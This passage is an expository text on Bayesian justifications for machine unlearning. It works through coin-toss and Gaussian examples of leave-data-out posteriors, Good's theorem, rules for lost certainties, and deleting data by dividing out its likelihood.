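# Bayesian justifications for removing the influence of data from trained models

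## Posterior beliefs, trained models and the removal of data

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning concerned with removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Deleting a record from a database is simple because the record is stored in one place. Training a model, however, adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to all the data together, so a single example can leave small traces across many parameters. Researchers therefore have to define what a model without the data would look like before they can say how to produce one.

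Bayesian statistics represents a learner's beliefs as a probability distribution and has one rule for updating that distribution when data arrive. If a learner follows the rule exactly, the beliefs it would have held without some of the data are well defined, and in simple cases they can be computed.

### Beliefs about a coin

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, which is the model's only parameter and can be any number between 0 and 1. Before the first toss, the learner needs a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses how plausible each value is. A common choice for a proportion is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape numbers, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so it treats every value of θ as equally plausible, and its mean is 0.5.

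Suppose 20 tosses give 14 heads. These tosses are the full data, D. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the data given the parameter, read as a function of the parameter. Here it is proportional to θ^14 × (1 − θ)^6. A coin with θ = 0.7 gives 14 heads in 20 tosses with probability 0.19, and a fair coin does so with probability 0.037, so the data favour 0.7 over 0.5 by about five to one. The likelihood only ranks values of θ against each other. To get a distribution over θ, Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior and rescales the product so that it totals 1:

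p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the data. For the coin, the multiplication reduces to adding counts. The chapter *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* in the textbook Bayes Rules! shows that a Beta(α, β) prior and y heads in n tosses give the posterior Beta(α + y, β + n − y). The flat prior and the 20 tosses therefore give Beta(15,7), with mean 15/22, or 0.682. The mean is slightly below the observed 70% because the flat prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail. The standard deviation falls from 0.289 to 0.097, and the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.96.

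The order of the tosses makes no difference. A learner who sees ten tosses today and ten tomorrow, and uses today's posterior as tomorrow's prior, also ends at Beta(15,7). The learner doesn't have to keep the tosses either, because the numbers of heads and tails contain all the information the tosses give about θ. Both properties make the coin a good example, but the second is rare. A neural network has no short list of counts that could replace its training data.

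People usually want predictions from a model and care little about its parameters. The predictive distribution supplies them by averaging over everything the learner still considers possible:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) × p(θ | D) dθ

The probability of heads on the next toss is the posterior mean, 0.682. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.474, a little more than 0.682 squared (0.465), because a first head would be further evidence that the coin leans towards heads.

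### The forget set and the retrained model

A removal request splits the training data into the forget set, D_f, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set, D_r, which holds the rest. The retrained model is the result of running the whole training procedure again on D_r alone. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) notes that the literature widely treats this model as the "gold standard". The reason is that D_f played no part in its training. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) likewise describes the ideal as a model that behaves identically to one whose training data never contained the deleted items.

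Some care is necessary in saying what "the same model" means. Training a neural network involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters and in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. For this reason the formal definition compares distributions over possible outcomes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if, for every dataset and every forget set,

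Unlearn(Train(D), D_f) has the same distribution as Train(D_r).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, use the same criterion but give the unlearning procedure access to the full data as well as the trained model and the forget set. Approximate unlearning relaxes the criterion by letting the two distributions differ by up to a chosen tolerance, under a chosen measure of distance. Yoon and colleagues do not specify the measure, which can compare parameters or outputs, but their baseline is always retraining on D_r. A popular version of approximate unlearning takes its measure from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of what outputs reveal about individual records.

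A model can meet this standard and still classify some forget-set examples correctly. A retrained model may do so because it has generalized from similar examples, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out, and a successfully unlearned model should then do so too. Unlearning only has to remove the extra knowledge that came from training on D_f. In the coin example, if someone withdraws a few tosses and the remaining ones still lean towards heads, the learner should still expect heads.

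The Bayesian counterpart of the retrained model is the leave-data-out posterior, p(θ | D_r), which is computed from only the prior and the retain set. The two are easy to confuse because retraining also produces a distribution over parameters. That distribution's spread comes from randomness in training, whereas the posterior's spread expresses the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. In the coin example, the same tosses always give the same Beta distribution, so learning involves no randomness, but the distribution still has nonzero width. The two distributions would coincide if training drew parameters at random from the posterior, but ordinary neural network training does not guarantee this.

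### Why people want data removed

Much of the early interest in removing the influence of data from trained models came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists these grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include cases where the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, where the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis exists, and where the processing was unlawful. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, interpret such laws, including Canadian and Californian ones, as covering the models that companies trained on the data as well as the database.

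Developers may also remove data to improve a model. Some training data are wrong or out of date, and some are poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted them to corrupt the model, perhaps by installing a backdoor that a secret trigger later activates. *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2020) describes a case in which a developer identifies a small part of the training data as malicious only after training, and unlearning it could restore the model's performance.

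Copyright and licensing disputes lead to further removal requests. Yoon and colleagues cite the lawsuits *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, as well as companies' contractual duties over data they hold. Developers also want to remove hazardous material, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. This aim fits the definitions above poorly. WMDP, a widely used benchmark for it, measures success by how far a model's accuracy drops on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it specifies no subset of the training data to delete. Even a model retrained without any of the dangerous documents might infer some of their content from ordinary science.

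Statisticians sometimes remove data even when nobody objects to it. In cross-validation, they hold out part of a dataset, work out the posterior from the remaining data, and check how well it predicts the held-out part. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) observe in *Coherent Information Deletion* that cross-validation and machine unlearning require the same operation, which is to move from the full-data posterior to the belief without a specified contribution.

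These motives differ in what they imply about the evidence. Poisoned data are misleading, so a learner who discovers the poisoning has a reason to reconsider its beliefs about θ. A user's withdrawal of consent does not suggest that the data were inaccurate. The justification for adopting the leave-data-out posterior therefore differs between the two cases, although the posterior is the same.

### The cost of retraining

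To retrain the coin model, we return to Beta(1,1) and count the remaining tosses. Retraining a large model repeats the most expensive step in its development, and it uses almost all of the original data because the forget set is usually small. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that retraining takes a prohibitive amount of time and storage. It also requires the developer to have kept the entire dataset.

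*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, collects estimates of training costs. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest single runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Estimates for the 2026 generation put individual training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These are outsiders' calculations, and the 2026 figure rests partly on a consultancy's work, but retraining would be expensive even if they were far off. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining computationally intractable for language models. That is a little strong, since developers do train such models from scratch, but they cannot repeat the run for every removal request.

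Some methods achieve exact unlearning with less computation than full retraining, but each has a restriction. Some simple models, such as naive Bayes classifiers, depend on the data only through sums, so a developer can update the sums when an item is removed, as with the coin's counts. For more complex models, a training scheme called SISA splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To remove items, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained them. Wang and colleagues note that the developer must store the divided dataset and intermediate versions of the models, and that the saving in computation disappears when a request affects many shards. SISA is also exact only relative to its own sharded training procedure, so it can't help a developer who has already trained one large network in the usual way. Yoon and colleagues judge exact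 unlearning rarely attainable for models of that size, which is why most research concerns approximations.

### How far one belief is from another

An approximation needs a measure of its error. The usual one in Bayesian work is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over the parameters it is

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(θ) × log( q(θ) / p(θ) ) dθ

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average, over values of θ drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable each value is under q than under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. A value of θ contributes heavily if q gives it substantial probability and p gives it almost none.

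Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the coin example, using natural logarithms, the divergence of the posterior Beta(15,7) from the flat prior is 0.92, while the divergence of the prior from the posterior is 6.39. The second value is larger because the flat prior puts substantial weight on values of θ near 0 and 1, where the posterior density is close to zero. Anyone who approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence therefore has to choose a direction, and the choice affects which errors the approximation will contain.

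Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of unlearning as the KL divergence from an approximate posterior, reached by unlearning directly, to the leave-data-out posterior. They initially preferred to compare predictions, but the predictive distributions often have no closed form. They prove instead that the divergence between the two predictive distributions never exceeds the divergence between the two beliefs about θ. Close predictions do not guarantee close beliefs, however, so a test based on a few predictions can miss most of a difference in belief. In the coin example, the divergence between the prior and posterior is 0.92, but the divergence between their predictions for a single toss, 0.5 and 0.682, is only 0.068.

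### Two questions about giving up data

Treating the retrained model as the goal of deletion is a convention, and a Bayesian can ask what justifies it. The first question is whether a rational learner may discard data at all. All 20 tosses provide information about θ, so a learner who wants only to know θ appears to have no reason to prefer the belief based on fewer of them.

The second question arises once the learner has decided, or been obliged, to remove a subset of the data. Montcho and colleagues ask what distribution should then replace the posterior based on the complete dataset. The natural candidate is the leave-data-out posterior, which one can compute for a simple model by dividing the forget set's likelihood out of the full posterior. But this choice needs an argument in its favour, because the learner could also keep the old belief, return to the prior or merely give the disputed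 data less weight.

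## Reasons a Bayesian can have for giving up evidence

Two results make it hard to see why a rational learner would discard data. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a learner never expects to make worse decisions after looking at free evidence. Conditioning, which means updating on new evidence by Bayes' rule, cannot lower a probability of 1, so a learner who is certain of a record has no ordinary way to become uncertain of it again.

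### Good's theorem

Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning a race given only its jockey and another given everything we know. Both probabilities can be correct relative to their evidence, so why should we bet on the second? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

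The proof is short. A learner has to choose an act a, whose utility u(a, θ) depends on the unknown θ. Before choosing, it can make a free observation with possible outcomes e. The contribution of one outcome to the expected utility of an act is

V(a, e) = ∫ u(a, θ) × p(e | θ) × p(θ) dθ

A learner who chooses now has to pick a single act for all outcomes and can expect max_a Σ_e V(a, e), while one who looks first can pick a different act for each outcome and can expect Σ_e max_a V(a, e). The second quantity is at least as large, because the best act for a given outcome does at least as well there as any act fixed in advance. The two are equal only if one act is best for every outcome. As Schwarz notes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima.

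Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, gives an example in which looking at evidence raises expected utility. The chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, but it is 95% if the barometer has fallen and 15% if it has not. Taking an umbrella has utility 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home has utility 0. Without the barometer, we leave the umbrella at home, because taking it has expected utility −0.2. Schurz's figures imply that the barometer falls with probability 0.0625. If we look first and take the umbrella only after a fall, our expected utility is 2.8 on those occasions and 0.175 overall, up from 0.

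Ayer asked about evidence we already hold, whereas the theorem concerns evidence we could acquire. Torsell reports that Good replied by treating existing evidence as a record and consulting it as a further free observation. On that reading, the theorem also covers stored training data.

The theorem can fail when its assumptions don't hold. One assumption is that the observation doesn't alter the value of the acts, but Schwarz points out that learning the villain's name can spoil a crime novel. Another is that the possible observations exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 positions, which an observer can read only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer wrongly concludes that the position is probably even. When the position is even,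 the observer concludes that it is probably odd. If a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and returns a dollar when it wins, the observer would decline both bets without looking, but would buy the losing one after looking.

A learner with a list of recorded tosses can tell exactly which records it has, so the clock example gives no reason to delete them. Good's argument applies to such a forget set as long as the learner's model of the data is right and using the records carries no penalty.

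### Certainty and conditioning

If P(E) = 1, then for any evidence F with positive probability,

P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F) = P(F) / P(F) = 1

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of a scientist who conditions on the result of an experiment and later learns that a laboratory assistant misreported it. The scientist now has strong evidence against the result, but ordinary conditioning cannot reduce its probability, because conditioning on it made it certain.

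Schurz recounts a related argument by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes. If a learner is certain of F, the laws of probability make P(H) equal to P(H | F) for every hypothesis H, so the learner's beliefs must already take F into account. A learner that is certain of all 20 tosses in the coin example, and knows nothing else relevant, cannot coherently hold the posterior based on only 15 of them. To move to this leave-data-out posterior, it has to learn something more, revise its model, separate its decisions from its beliefs, or stop being certain of the data.

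### Evidence that the data were unreliable

Suppose that the learner receives a report R that the forget set is unreliable. It keeps all its evidence and conditions on the report as well:

p(θ | D_f, D_r, R) ∝ p(θ | D_r) × p(D_f, R | θ, D_r)

The result is exactly the leave-data-out posterior when the last factor has the same value for every θ that the retain set leaves possible. This factor equals p(R | θ, D_r) × p(D_f | θ, D_r, R), so it is enough that the report is not itself evidence about θ and that, once the learner has the report, the values in the forget set do not depend on θ.

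Suppose a second sensor recorded five of the 20 tosses, all as heads, and the learner then discovers that this sensor records heads whatever the coin does. The five records would have been the same for any θ, and the fault has nothing to do with the coin, so both conditions hold. The other 15 tosses gave nine heads and six tails, so the posterior is Beta(10,7), with a mean of 10/17, or 0.588, compared with 0.682 before the discovery. The learner hasn't given up any evidence, because it remains certain that the sensor recorded five heads and has learned that those records carry no information about the coin.

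Suppose the learner only suspects a fault and gives it a prior probability of 0.5. A broken sensor would record five heads with probability 1. A working one would do so with probability 0.098, the average of θ^5 over the belief Beta(10,7) that the other 15 tosses support. The five heads therefore favour a fault by about ten to one and raise its probability to 0.91. The posterior for θ is a mixture of Beta(10,7) with weight 0.91 and Beta(15,7) with weight 0.09, and its mean is about 0.597. The learner has discounted the five records without deleting them. With a prior suspicion of only 1%, the probability of a fault would rise to about 9%, and the mean would be 0.673.

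Both conditions can fail. If the sensor jams only after the coin has landed heads many times, a report that it jammed is evidence that the coin favours heads. If the sensor records the true result 80% of the time and the opposite result otherwise, deleting its records discards some information about the coin. If an attacker knows which way the coin leans and always plants the less likely result, a learner who knows this policy should take five planted heads as proof that the coin favours tails. Deleting them would leave the learner's belief too favourable to heads.

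### A wrong model of the forget set

The learner in the last example could respond to the report because its model already allowed for a broken sensor. A learner who had never considered that possibility would have nothing to condition on. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes someone who gives two rival theories probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and then hears of a plausible third. The first two probabilities add to 1, so conditioning can never give the third theory a positive probability. Meacham considers several responses that each add something to ordinary conditioning, such as treating the old beliefs as an error to correct or adopting a separate rule for enlarging the set of hypotheses.

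Suppose the learner finds out that the five heads came from a different coin, with its own unknown bias φ. It writes a new model in which those five results depend on φ instead of θ. If its prior treats the two biases as independent, averaging over φ gives the five heads the same probability for every θ, and the posterior for θ is again Beta(10,7). But if the same faulty press stamped both coins, their biases are probably similar, and the five heads are still weak evidence about θ. Deletion is therefore a fallback for a learner who knows the old likelihood was wrong but cannot yet say how the two coins are related.

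This justification is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the value of evidence under the learner's own model. Consider a ticket that costs 0.64 and pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. A learner who wrongly attributes all 20 results to one coin values the ticket at 0.682 and buys it. On the corrected model with independent biases, the ticket is worth only 0.588, so the expected loss is 0.052. The learner would have done better without the five records, even though it expected to gain from them. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by Geanakoplos in which taking a signal at face value is one of several mistakes that make free information harmful.

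### Laws and promises

A court order or a promise to a user may prevent a developer from using records that are accurate and correctly modelled. Good's theorem covers only free evidence, and Ahmed and Salow make an exception for anything the agent regards as a cost. That would include a fine, a broken promise or a wrong done to the user. In the umbrella example, consulting the barometer is worth 0.175 in expectation, so someone who would lose more than that by consulting it should not do so.

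The calculation changes once we have looked at the barometer. If it has fallen, leaving the umbrella at home lowers our expected utility by 2.8, and if it has not, leaving the umbrella loses us nothing. A promise to ignore a record can therefore be reasonable when we make it, even though keeping it may later lower our expected utility. Since the evidence gives us no reason to accept that loss, the moral or legal reason for the promise has to justify it.

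Suppose the rule bars the forget set and leaves the retain set free to use. By Good's theorem, the learner should then use all the retained data rather than return to the prior or use only part of them. This gives a reason to base decisions on the leave-data-out posterior. By the argument of Hempel and Suppes, however, a learner who remembers the deleted tosses should still have the belief Beta(15,7) about the coin. The learner can comply with the rule by acting on the leave-data-out posterior instead of this belief, much as a judge may disregard inadmissible evidence while still knowing it. A developer can avoid this split between belief and action by letting a model without the deleted records make the decisions.

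Ignoring evidence sometimes leaves a Bayesian's beliefs unchanged. Schurz considers anti-discrimination rules that require employers to disregard an applicant's sex, and argues that they only appear to conflict with the principle of total evidence. Once an employer has taken into account the qualities that directly cause good performance, the applicant's sex does not change the prediction. If the same were true of a forget set, p(θ | D_f, D_r) would equal p(θ | D_r), and deletion would change no belief. But Schurz's argument requires the employer to know the relevant qualities, and it rarely applies to training data. Each toss of the coin, for example, gives new information about θ, whatever the other tosses have shown.

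### Removing a certainty or adding a proposition

The learner may also have become certain of something without good grounds. Porta Mana (2018), in *Unlearning and Seyab's theorem*, explores this possibility in a dialogue between two students, Salviati and Simplicio. Salviati observes that the rules of probability relate our beliefs with a proposition A to our beliefs without it, and that nothing in the rules fixes which come first in time. If we discover that our certainty of A was unfounded, we can rearrange Bayes' rule. For background knowledge I and any proposition B,

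P(B | I) = P(A | I) × P(B | A, I) / P(A | B, I)

Salviati calls this "Seyab's theorem" ("Bayes" spelled backwards). If B is a statement about θ, A is the forget set, and I includes the retain set, the formula divides the forget set's likelihood out of the posterior.

Salviati's first example is someone who forgets A. Simplicio objects that this person would probably forget the value of P(B | A, I) too, and that a written note of the value would remind them that A was true. Salviati accepts this and turns to unfounded certainty. Simplicio objects that treating A as certain rules out its becoming uncertain. Salviati asks where the rules of probability forbid us to remove a proposition we have conditioned on. Simplicio concedes that the rules do not prescribe what we should treat as known, but thinks that this should reflect our state of knowledge. Salviati agrees, and concludes that we should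 drop A once we become unsure of it.

Simplicio then suggests that we may never have been certain of A itself, but only of some other proposition O that made A almost certain. Later we learned O′, which cancelled the support that O gave. When we condition on O, O′ and I together, our belief in B returns nearly to P(B | I), so we have unlearned A by adding a proposition. Salviati replies that we might become unsure of O as well, and would then need a further proposition to explain that, and so on without end. He asks why we shouldn't simply remove A if the two methods give practically the same numbers. Simplicio has no proof that removing A is contradictory, and the dialogue leaves the question open.

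In the sensor example, which follows Simplicio's account, O is the set of five records, A is the claim that the coin really landed heads on those tosses, and O′ is the report that the sensor was stuck. The two methods agree only if O and O′ affect our belief in B solely through A, an assumption that Simplicio leaves unstated. A sensor that jams after too many heads violates this assumption, so Salviati's formula would give the wrong belief about the coin. Salviati's method needs less information because it takes the decision to remove A as given. Simplicio's method includes the evidence for that decision, so it can also show when removal would be a mistake.

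### Rules for lost certainties

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum has developed a formal rule for agents who lose certainties. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, first restricted conditioning to periods in which the agent loses none, so that the rule gave no verdict about the other cases. The later book *Quitting Certainties* replaces the restriction with a principle called Generalized Conditionalization, which Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, sets out. Let t and u be an earlier and a later time, L the conjunction of all the certainties that the agent has lost between them, and G the conjunction of all those it has gained. Then, for any proposition X,

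P_u(X | L) = P_t(X | G)

provided that P_u(L) and P_t(G) are both positive. If the agent has lost nothing, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. If it has only lost certainties, its new beliefs must be such that relearning L would restore the old ones. In the coin example, the learner goes from 20 tosses to 15 by losing five heads. The rule requires a belief about θ that would turn back into Beta(15,7) on seeing five heads again. If the likelihood is the same as before, only Beta(10,7) has this property.

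Smith illustrates the rule with a die. Someone rolls a six, sees it, and a year later has forgotten the result. The rule returns this person's probability for a six to its value before the roll, 1/6, which seems right. But memories usually fade gradually. As soon as the person's confidence falls slightly below 1, the rule requires it to drop all the way to 1/6, unless the person is still certain of something else relevant, such as seeming to remember a six. Smith points out that this certainty can fade too, and then the problem returns. The objection is less serious for deleted data, because a learner loses whole records at an identifiable time.

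Another approach never updates yesterday's belief at all. The learner keeps a fixed initial prior, which Meacham calls an ur-prior, and conditions it afresh on whatever evidence it currently has:

current belief in X = P_0(X | current evidence)

When a Bayesian gives up some evidence, the belief changes to match what remains. Skyrms's *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* compares this to keeping a diary of the original prior and everything learned since. To correct an error, the learner crosses out the entry and recomputes. Retraining a model without the removed data follows the same procedure. The diary can grow very long, but for a coin it need only record the numbers of tosses and heads. If the learner started with a uniform prior and saw 14 heads in 20 tosses, removing five of the heads leaves nine heads in 15 tosses, and the belief becomes Beta(10,7).

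Not everyone accepts that losing evidence should change beliefs in this way. Meacham reports a defence of ordinary conditioning on which it describes ideal agents, who never lose evidence, but this offers no guidance for an agent who has lost some. *Bayesianism and self-doubt* (2020) instead defends returning to earlier priors when an agent's epistemic position has deteriorated, with memory loss as its main example.

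These rules determine what to believe after removing a certainty, but give little help in deciding whether to remove it. Rescorla notes that Skyrms does not model the reasons for crossing out an entry, and that Titelbaum admits difficulty with agents who become certain because of some evidence and later find that evidence undermined. Rescorla's proposal allows conditioning on events that previously had probability zero and can replace a misreported measurement with a corrected one, but it cannot yet handle a scientist who learns that the assistant who reported a measurement is a pathological liar when the report happened to be true. A learner can avoid much of this difficulty by being certain only of what a sensor or an assistant reported and leaving open whether the report was true. Ordinary conditioning can then account for later evidence of unreliability.

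### Deletion requests as evidence

A learner who deletes some data usually still knows that someone asked for the deletion. Suppose that 20 people each toss the coin once and submit the result, and five later withdraw. The remaining results are nine heads and six tails. If Q is the fact that these five people withdrew and the others did not, a learner who uses everything it still knows should believe

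p(θ | D_r, Q) ∝ p(θ | D_r) × p(Q | θ, D_r)

Ignoring the request is harmless when p(Q | θ, D_r) is the same for every θ. This would be true if people withdrew because they were moving abroad, regardless of how their coin had landed.

The withdrawals would themselves be evidence about θ if people who tossed heads were more likely to withdraw than people who tossed tails. Suppose each person decides independently, withdrawing with probability a after heads and b after tails. Each withdrawal then multiplies the belief about θ by aθ + b(1 − θ). If a and b are equal, this factor is constant and the belief stays at Beta(10,7). If only people with heads ever withdraw, b is zero and the five withdrawals multiply the belief by θ^5, up to a constant. The learner can work out that the missing results were all heads, and it returns to Beta(15,7), as if it had deleted nothing. If people with heads are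 three times as likely to withdraw as people with tails, the mean is 0.645, about midway between the means with and without the five results.

Whether the learner should use the information in a deletion request depends on the reason for the deletion. If a user reports that a sensor was broken and asks a developer to remove its records, the developer should take the report into account. If the purpose is to erase a person's data, using the request to reconstruct the data would defeat that purpose. The leave-data-out posterior and the retrained model both depend only on the retain set, so they exclude both the request and the deleted records.

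This exclusion can make the remaining belief less accurate. After selective withdrawals, the retain set becomes filtered evidence. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* examines such evidence using a speaker who can choose what to reveal but cannot falsify it. If people whose result is heads withdraw more often, a learner who ignores this will underestimate θ. An adversary could deliberately cause the same error by choosing which records to withdraw. More retained data would not correct the error if the pattern of withdrawals stayed the same. The learner would have to know or estimate how the chance of withdrawal depends on the result.

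## Removing data by dividing out its likelihood

A learner that has decided to give up the forget set, and to take the retain set at face value, still has to compute the leave-data-out posterior. It could return to the prior and process the retain set again, but it can also start from the posterior it already has. For a learner who has seen D_r and then sees D_f, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | D) = p(θ | D_r) × p(D_f | θ, D_r) / p(D_f | D_r)

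The denominator is the probability that the learner would have given to the forget set after seeing only the retain set. It does not depend on θ, so we can rearrange the equation and drop the constant:

p(θ | D_r) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(D_f | θ, D_r)

This is what Salviati called Seyab's theorem, applied to θ. When the learner took in D_f, it multiplied the probability of each θ by the likelihood of D_f under that θ, and the division cancels this factor. The learner therefore has to divide by the likelihood it actually used, even if that likelihood was wrong. In the stuck sensor example, the learner treated five recorded heads as real tosses and multiplied by θ^5, so it has to divide by θ^5.

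The rule is simpler when the data are conditionally independent given θ, which means that once we know θ, the retain set gives no further information about the forget set. Coin tosses have this property. The divisor is then p(D_f | θ), and Nguyen and colleagues state the rule in this form. A developer with an exact posterior needs only that posterior and the forget set, and so could delete data without having kept the rest of the dataset.

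### Two worked deletions

In the coin example, the posterior Beta(15,7) is proportional to θ^14 × (1 − θ)^6. Dividing by θ^5 leaves θ^9 × (1 − θ)^6, which is Beta(10,7) up to a constant. To find the constant, we integrate the quotient over θ:

C = ∫ p(θ | D) / p(D_f | θ, D_r) dθ = (17 × 18 × 19 × 20 × 21) / (10 × 11 × 12 × 13 × 14) ≈ 10.2

The reciprocal of C is 0.098, which is also the probability of five heads given the other 15 tosses, as in the sensor example. C equals 1/p(D_f | D_r) whenever the division is exact, so a large C means that the deleted data were improbable given the retain set.

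The second example is a quantity θ that we measure with Gaussian noise of variance 1. With a flat prior over the whole number line, n measurements with mean m give a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance 1/n. Ten measurements with mean 2 therefore give mean 2 and variance 0.1. Suppose three of the ten, with mean 4, have to go. Up to constants, the posterior is exp(−5(θ − 2)²) and the likelihood of the three points is exp(−1.5(θ − 4)²). Division subtracts one exponent from the other:

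−5(θ − 2)² + 1.5(θ − 4)² = −3.5(θ − 8/7)² + constant

The result is a Gaussian with mean 8/7, or 1.143, and variance 1/7. The ten measurements add up to 20 and the three deleted ones to 12, so the remaining seven add up to 8 and their mean is 8/7. Deletion makes the estimate less certain and moves it away from the deleted points.

The three points were also surprising. The other seven alone give a prediction of about 1.14 for the mean of three new measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the observed mean of 4 is more than four standard deviations away. Computed from the density of the observed mean, C is about 9,100.

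### Data that depend on one another

Suppose two instruments measure θ, each with an error of variance 1, and a shared source of error gives the two errors a correlation of 0.5. The readings are 1 and 2. With a flat prior, the posterior has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Deleting the reading of 2 should leave a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1.

To get this result, the learner has to divide by p(D_f | θ, D_r). Given θ and the first reading, the second is Gaussian with mean 0.5θ + 0.5 and variance 0.75, and dividing by that density gives the correct belief. If the learner ignores the correlation and divides by p(D_f | θ), it gets mean 0 and variance 3. The estimate has moved past the remaining reading, and its variance is three times what it should be. Because of the shared error, the second reading added less information than it would have alone, so dividing by its stand-alone likelihood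 removes more than the learner gained from it.

In general, the divisor is p(D | θ) / p(D_r | θ). The denominator averages over every value that the deleted data might have had, and often has no closed form. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2018), in *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation*, derive convenient formulas for two families of dependent data. For the normal family, inverting the covariance matrix once gives the divisor for each data point, while the direct method inverts a separate matrix for each point. When the covariance depends on θ, as it usually does, the developer must repeat the inversion for each value of θ. When the data are dependent, the calculation also uses the retained data, so the developer can't discard them.

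Dependence can also make it unclear which model we want to recover. Bürkner and colleagues analyse burglaries and vehicle thefts in 49 neighbourhoods of Columbus, Ohio, with a model in which each neighbourhood's crime rate depends on the rates around it. Dropping one neighbourhood and fitting the same kind of model to the other 48 changes the assumptions about those 48. To avoid this, they keep the neighbourhood in the model and treat its crime rate as a missing value.

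Division also gives the posterior with a missing value, in which the neighbourhood's position, household income and housing value still affect the model's predictions nearby. This might satisfy a request to delete one crime figure, but removing every trace of the neighbourhood would require fitting the smaller model.

### When the division works

Dividing out the likelihood of the forget set works only if that likelihood is positive wherever the leave-data-out posterior puts probability. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the learner gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. Five heads raise the probability of a two-headed coin to 32/33, or about 0.97, and a tail then reduces it to zero. To delete the tail, the learner would have to divide zero by zero, and it cannot tell from the posterior whether the two-headed hypothesis had a probability of 0.97 or 0.01 before the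 tail. If it divides only where the likelihood is positive, it remains certain that the coin is fair. The error is not apparent from the normalizing constant, which comes out as 2, although the true value of 1/p(D_f | D_r) is 66.

This problem arose decades ago in software for Bayesian networks, which represent many variables and the conditional probabilities that link them. A user might want to retract one finding and see how the conclusions changed, but the standard algorithm overwrote its probability tables as evidence came in. Jensen (1995), in *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks*, notes that "if 0's are introduced you cannot restore the table". Jensen's alternative keeps the original tables and stores each finding as a separate factor, so a user can retract a finding by leaving out its factor. Jensen estimates that this very seldom takes more than twice the computing time. The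 coin example avoids the difficulty when the prior is continuous, because five heads are impossible only at θ = 0, which has zero prior probability.

Montcho and colleagues also assume that C is finite. If the posterior is exact and really contained the forget set, and the likelihood is positive as above, this follows automatically. Substituting Bayes' rule for p(θ | D) cancels the likelihood:

C = ∫ p(θ | D_r) / p(D_f | D_r) dθ = 1 / p(D_f | D_r)

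The last step holds because the leave-data-out posterior integrates to 1. The probability p(D_f | D_r) is positive, since otherwise the learner could not have conditioned on D_f.

An infinite C therefore indicates a problem, possibly that the forget set was never in the posterior. For example, deleting 15 heads from Beta(15,7), which contains only 14, gives θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^6, and the area under this curve is infinite. But a finite C does not prove that the deletion was legitimate. If a developer mistakenly processes the request for five heads twice, the posterior goes from Beta(15,7) to Beta(10,7) and then to Beta(5,7), a valid distribution that reflects only four of the nine heads that should have remained. C can also be infinite when the posterior is only an approximation, which a later section discusses.

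Another cause is an improper prior, one whose total probability is infinite. The flat prior in the Gaussian example is improper, so deleting all ten measurements leaves no probability distribution. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2008) shows exactly when a probability distribution remains after deletion in linear regression with unknown noise variance and a standard noninformative prior. The retained points must outnumber the regression coefficients and determine all of them, and the model must not fit those points perfectly. For a straight line, this means at least three retained points that do not all lie on one line. With a proper prior, a learner can delete everything and return to the prior.

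### Zellner's account of information

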